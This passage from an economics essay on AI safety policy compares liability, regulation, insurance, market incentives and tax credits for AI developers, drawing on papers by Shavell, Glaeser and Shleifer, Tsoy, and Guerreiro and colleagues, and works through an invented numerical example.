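*Markets versus Governments*, a 2008 article by Acemoglu and colleagues, examines when people do better with markets than with a government run by selfish politicians. In the model, people's ability to earn changes unpredictably, and they want protection against bad years. A government can ask people about their circumstances and make the lucky support the unlucky. But, as in Acemoglu and colleagues' other papers, citizens have to reward politicians for not abusing that information and power. Markets don't require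 these rewards, but they allow only trades that still suit both sides afterwards. In the simplest market, nobody can see anyone else's record, so people protect themselves by saving or working more. In a more complex one, they agree to help each other and exclude anyone who breaks the agreement.

Governments do better than markets when politicians are patient or when institutions limit what they can take, but worse when politicians can take everything and care only about the present. People who don't mind risk are also better off with the simplest market, because a government would make them pay for protection they don't need. The case for government can grow as people become more cautious, but in the more complex market it eventually weakens again, because very cautious people would be hurt so much by exclusion that they keep their agreements without a government.

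The article is about sharing income risk, not safety, and everyone in its model takes part in the trades. But a patient whose hospital loses power in an AI cyberattack may never have bought anything from the developer. In the running example, if customers pay nothing extra to protect such strangers and there is no law, a low-cost developer will choose safety level 0.

Acemoglu and colleagues rule out replacing the government with a large private insurer, because anyone with the government's information and power would be tempted to abuse them. This argument does carry over to AI oversight, since an insurer whose approval every developer needed would have to be watched as closely as a government agency.

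### Lawsuits and inspections

Liability lets people who have no contract with a developer make it pay for harming them. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) identified four considerations that determine whether liability works better than regulation. For AI, some of them favor liability and others favor regulation.

| Consideration | Liability works better if | The case of AI |
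|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Companies know their own risks better than the state does | Usually true, though developers can also miss dangers |
| Ability to pay | Companies can pay for all the harm they do | True for most everyday errors, false for catastrophes |
| Chance of a lawsuit | Victims can tell who harmed them and prove it | Often doubtful, for example after an anonymous scam |
| Administrative costs | Going to court is cheaper than constant inspection | Probably true where accidents are rare |

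Shavell concluded that courts should handle the typical accident, while serious hazards to health or the environment need direct limits.

In later work, Shavell (2012) made a stronger case for liability based on negligence, under which a company pays only if it was careless. An inspector has to check companies even if nothing goes wrong, but a court looks only at those that have caused harm. If checking or investigating one company costs $1 million, checking 100 companies annually costs $100 million, while investigating two that caused accidents costs $2 million. Courts can therefore afford to examine each case in more detail. But this saving is worth little when the first accident could be a catastrophe.

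Companies can also defeat the law by bribing officials, intimidating them or delaying a case for years. Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *The Rise of the Regulatory State*, assume that a company will do this whenever the penalty is larger than the cost of escaping it. If so, the best law is often the one that can work with the smallest penalty.

In a made-up example, suppose a safeguard costs a company $10 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of an accident from 2% to 1%. Also suppose an inspector would have a 50% chance of noticing if the safeguard were missing.

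| Rule | When the company pays | Smallest penalty that makes the safeguard worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | An inspector finds the safeguard missing | $20 million |
| Negligence | An accident happens and the safeguard was missing | $500 million |
| Strict liability | Any accident happens | $1 billion |

If the company can escape any penalty by spending $100 million, only regulation will work. If escaping costs $600 million, a negligence rule will work too. If it costs only $10 million, no rule will work, and the country is better off without one because companies would spend money to evade it. The drawback of regulation is that an inspector who cannot tell which companies need the safeguard must require it of all of them.

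Large companies are the most likely to subvert the courts, because the damages they face grow with their size while the cost of influencing a judge does not. Glaeser and Shleifer use this to explain why American regulators took over much of the courts' work between 1887 and 1917, after railways and industrial trusts had grown huge. They cite an estimate that families of workers killed in industrial accidents received eight months' pay on average, and that about 40% received nothing.

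The argument for regulation depends on inspectors being more likely to find a missing safeguard than an accident is to happen. This is plausible for access controls on a model's weights but less so for a model's hidden tendency to deceive. *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business* argues that companies can subvert regulators as well as courts, so neither is better in every case.

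Penalties also have to be large enough to influence developers. If a developer had a 50% chance of being caught, SB 53's maximum fine would justify spending at most $500,000 on a safeguard.

### Courts against a lobbied government

The running example can compare liability with a standard that a developer has lobbied to weaken. As before, the figures are invented and in billions of dollars a year. A low-cost developer spends s² to reach safety level s, and the remaining harm is 72 − 12s. If courts make the developer pay a share β of that harm, its total cost is

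s² + β(72 − 12s).

An extra unit of safety saves the developer 12β in damages and costs it about 2s, so it chooses a safety level of s = 6β. The lobbied standard is 6a/(1 + a), where a is the weight the government puts on public welfare. Liability is therefore stricter than the lobbied standard when β is greater than a/(1 + a).

| Share of harm recovered (β) | Safety level | Net benefit | Courts are stricter than the government if a is below |
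|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 13.0 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 27.0 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 4.5 | 33.8 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 5.4 | 35.6 | 9 |

If a is 1 and courts can recover a fifth of the harm, liability produces a safety level of 1.2 and politics produces a level of 3. The standard set under lobbying is then worth more than twice as much to the public as the level set by liability, even though it is only half as strict as it should be.

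β could easily fall to a fifth, for example if victims sued over half the harm, won half of those cases and collected 80% of what the court awarded. For catastrophes, β would be lower still. If a company worth $1 trillion caused $10 trillion of damage, victims could recover at most a tenth of it, and less if the disaster made the company's share price collapse. Once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt the company, liability gives it no further reason to limit the damage.

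Under liability, the state still doesn't need to learn a developer's costs, because a high-cost developer would choose 3β by itself. Liability therefore does better than the best single standard, which is worth $24 billion on average, if β is above two-thirds.

However, politics also affects β. In California, SB 1047 included a right for the state to sue for damages, but SB 53 left it out. Judges can limit liability too. In 1866 a New York court held a railway responsible for only the nearest of the houses its fire had destroyed, partly because "no private fortune could be adequate" to pay for the rest, as quoted by Glaeser and Shleifer.

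Developers also have more reason to lobby against liability than against a standard that produces the same safety. A standard of 3 costs a low-cost developer $9 billion. Liability with a β of 0.5 produces the same safety level but costs the developer $27 billion, because it also pays for half of the remaining harm. In the example, the developer's cost under liability equals the public's net benefit at every β. A legislature that valued contributions more than welfare would therefore abolish liability altogether, whereas if it were setting a standard, it would keep a weak one. A legislature that valued welfare more would keep full liability.

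But liability has a political advantage because the right to sue already exists. The obstacles in Congress that stop new safety rules also make it hard to abolish existing rights.

### Two models of the AI market

Companies that buy AI models for their own products may pay for safety because errors embarrass them or lead to fines. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies how much this encourages the developer to invest in safety. In the paper's model, one developer serves several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The developer first decides how much to spend on safety training, then negotiates a fee with each firm separately. Each firm can add more safety training before it competes for customers. The firms bear the losses from accidents, and more training data makes accidents less likely.

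Competition leads the firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because each gains customers when its costs fall below its rivals'. The developer may invest too little, because it receives only part of what its work is worth to the firms. For example, suppose an improvement costs the developer $20 million and saves ten firms $3 million each. If the developer can recover half of that $30 million through higher fees, it would receive only $15 million, so it doesn't make the improvement, although the developer and the firms together would have gained $10 million. The firms would be willing to pay more as a group, but each negotiates alone.

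Tsoy finds that minimum safety levels for either the developer or the firms do not reduce total investment and can raise it. In Laufer and colleagues' model, a weak rule for specialists can backfire. The results differ because Tsoy models competition and costs differently. Fines for accidents also increase investment but reduce profits, so they may slow the adoption of AI. Very strict rules might drive the developer out of the market. Subsidies increase both investment and profits, but someone has to pay for them, and Tsoy suggests recovering part of the money by taxing the companies that benefit.

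These results assume that regulators enforce every rule perfectly and that all firms are alike. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophes and looks only at more ordinary errors, such as bad legal advice. The main welfare measure does not directly count harm to consumers. The model therefore shows that markets can underinvest even in the kind of safety that business customers want.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) is about the harm that AI developers cause to others. In the paper, a developer can release a model to everyone or test it first on a limited number of users. Testing may reveal how harmful the model is, and the developer can then release it widely or withdraw it. If the developer and the public agree about the risks, making the developer pay for all the harm leads it to test and release exactly as the public would want.

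Making a developer pay for all the harm it causes fails if the developer is more optimistic than the public, because it expects less harm and therefore a smaller bill. In the running example, a developer that believed the harm was half its true size would choose level 3 instead of 6. The government could correct for this with a tax based on expected harm, but it would have to know what the developer believed, and optimistic developers would hide their optimism to avoid a higher tax.

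Guerreiro and colleagues propose limiting the number of users instead. When the risk is uncertain enough, the regulator decides how many users can take part in a test release, then uses the results to approve a full release or order a withdrawal. Every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as the public, so each one wants to release to at least as many users as the limit allows, and the regulator doesn't need to know how optimistic it is. The policy still works when a developer cannot pay damages greater than its revenue, whereas liability fails in that case even if everyone agrees about the risks.

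The solution assumes that a regulator can reverse a release, which it cannot do once a developer has published its model's weights. It also treats the public's beliefs as the right ones for judging welfare, so an overly fearful public could block a good model. Most importantly, the regulator must be willing to withdraw a model that has become valuable, and it may become less willing over time. Guerreiro and colleagues mention regulatory capture as a significant risk but do not include it in their economic model.

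They think the European Union's testing schemes resemble their policy, while American reliance on lawsuits makes more sense if developers know the risks better than the government does.

### What customers, insurers and investors enforce now

Customers sometimes reward safety. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) notes that Ford gained little from offering seat belts for $9 in the 1950s, while Volvo later built a successful brand on safety. But a seat belt protects the person who buys the car, whereas a developer that prevents its model from helping to build a weapon mostly protects people who are not its customers.

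Courts already make some companies pay for ordinary AI errors. AI Central's *The coverage gap* mentions that Air Canada had to honour a discount that its chatbot had invented. Wolf River Electric, an American solar company, is seeking more than $110 million from Google over a false statement in an AI search summary. In both cases, it was easy to see who had been harmed and whose system had caused the harm.

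Insurers could in theory push AI companies to be safer by charging careless ones more or requiring tests before selling them a policy. So far, many have tried to avoid the risk instead. AIG, WR Berkley and Great American asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusion yet. Since January 2026, insurers have also been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage and advertising claims, according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*.

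These exclusions are optional, and in April the law firm Jones Day wrote in *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) that many ordinary policies still covered AI losses. Insurers were also starting to sell separate AI policies. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) described a market divided over coverage, with no clear standard. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reported that by November the insurance specialist Erin Kenneally thought insurers were removing AI cover faster than they were adding it. Her company sells evidence to insurers that want to price AI risk, so she benefits if insurers think they lack that evidence. But *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) also reported that exclusions were spreading.

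Insurers worry most about many claims at once. AI Central quotes Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon as saying the industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company. But a fault in a widely used model could cause thousands of losses at the same time, and insurers cannot spread that risk across customers who all depend on the same model. Insurers are therefore least willing to cover the large disasters that courts also handle badly.

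An insurance exclusion can make a rich company more careful, because the company has to pay for its own mistakes. If the company is small, the exclusion may only mean that victims receive nothing. Most policies with these exclusions cover businesses that use AI, so the exclusions put pressure on developers only if those businesses demand safer models or refuse to buy.

There is less evidence that investors enforce safety. Shareholders can sue a company that exaggerates what its AI can do, but such a lawsuit protects their own money, and the company's insurance may cover the cost. Investors keep the profits from a risk that succeeds, while limited liability protects them from paying for most of the harm if it fails.

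### Paying companies to be safer

Governments can also reward safety instead of penalizing developers who neglect it. Arbel proposes tax credits for safety research, tax cuts for customers who choose certified models, priority for safer companies in government contracts, and a presidential medal. Such measures are easier to pass because they add no compliance costs and politicians can present them as support for American industry. Arbel points to a 1983 law that gave drug companies tax credits to develop treatments for rare diseases. Regulators approved hundreds of these treatments in the following decades.

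A reward for customers could also influence foreign developers that want to sell in the United States, as American energy-efficiency incentives influenced foreign appliance makers. Research credits could help regulators learn which safeguards work before they require any.

However, a tax credit that covers part of the cost of safety works only if the developer already gains something from being safe. In the running example, a credit that pays a share c of the cost leads a low-cost developer to choose

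s = 6β/(1 − c).

| Credit (c) | Safety level if β is 0 | Safety level if β is 0.2 | Yearly cost to the government if β is 0.2 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| 80% | 0 | 6 | 28.8 |

The 50% credit is good value here because it raises the public's net benefit from $13 billion to $23 billion. But part of the money pays for safeguards the developer would have bought anyway. A developer with nothing to gain from safety will not respond to a partial credit, so rewards work better alongside liability than in place of it.

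As with training rules, it is hard to tell safety work from other research, and many safety benchmarks improve simply because models become more capable. Arbel thinks companies have little reason to divert modest subsidies to capability research, which they already have ample reason to fund, and proposes audits as a further protection. But a company could relabel existing work as safety research and keep the credit. Companies that receive the money would also have a reason to lobby for a looser definition of safety research.

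Medals are much cheaper, but the evidence that they work is weaker than it looks. Arbel notes that workplaces in an American safety recognition programme have injury rates about 50% below their industry averages. The programme may have caused some of that difference, but safe workplaces are also more likely to apply.

Governments can use contracts to push AI developers toward stricter or looser safety standards. Arbel cites the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic as proof that federal purchasing power matters, but in that dispute the government used that power to demand fewer restrictions.

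### Using both

Courts and markets work best when harms are frequent, victims can identify the company responsible, and the company can pay. They can respond to a new kind of harm before legislators know about it, and they use developers' knowledge of their own systems. The case for government standards is stronger when harms are rare, enormous or hard to trace, because only an authority that can act beforehand can prevent the first catastrophe. Even a standard shaped by lobbying can be better than relying on lawsuits when the company responsible is bankrupt and can't pay damages.

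In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, Shavell (1984) shows that using liability and regulation together is generally better than relying on either alone. Regulators lack information about each company's risks, while companies expect to escape some lawsuits or be unable to pay damages in full, so each method partly makes up for the other's weakness. Glaeser and Shleifer also consider combining litigation with regulation in the 2003 version of their paper.

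Suppose politics produces a single weak standard of 2, courts recover half the harm, and a developer is equally likely to have low or high costs.

| Policy | Low-cost developer's level | High-cost developer's level | Average net benefit ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of 2 alone | 2 | 2 | 18 |
| Liability alone | 3 | 1.5 | 20.25 |
| Both | 3 | 2 | 21.5 |

The standard raises the high-cost developer's safety level, while liability makes the low-cost developer do more than the minimum. The two can also strengthen each other. Incident reports and audits can give victims the evidence they need to sue. If reporting and audit duties raised β from 0.2 to 0.32, a low-cost developer facing liability alone would move from level 1.2 to 1.9, even if those duties required no safeguards. Compulsory insurance could also raise β by guaranteeing that victims are paid up to some limit, if insurers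 were willing to sell it.

Developers will often ask for protection from lawsuits in return for accepting a standard. In the example, this deal would cut the average from $21.5 billion to $18 billion, which is less than the courts would have achieved without any standard. A weak standard is therefore much more valuable if it preserves the right to sue.
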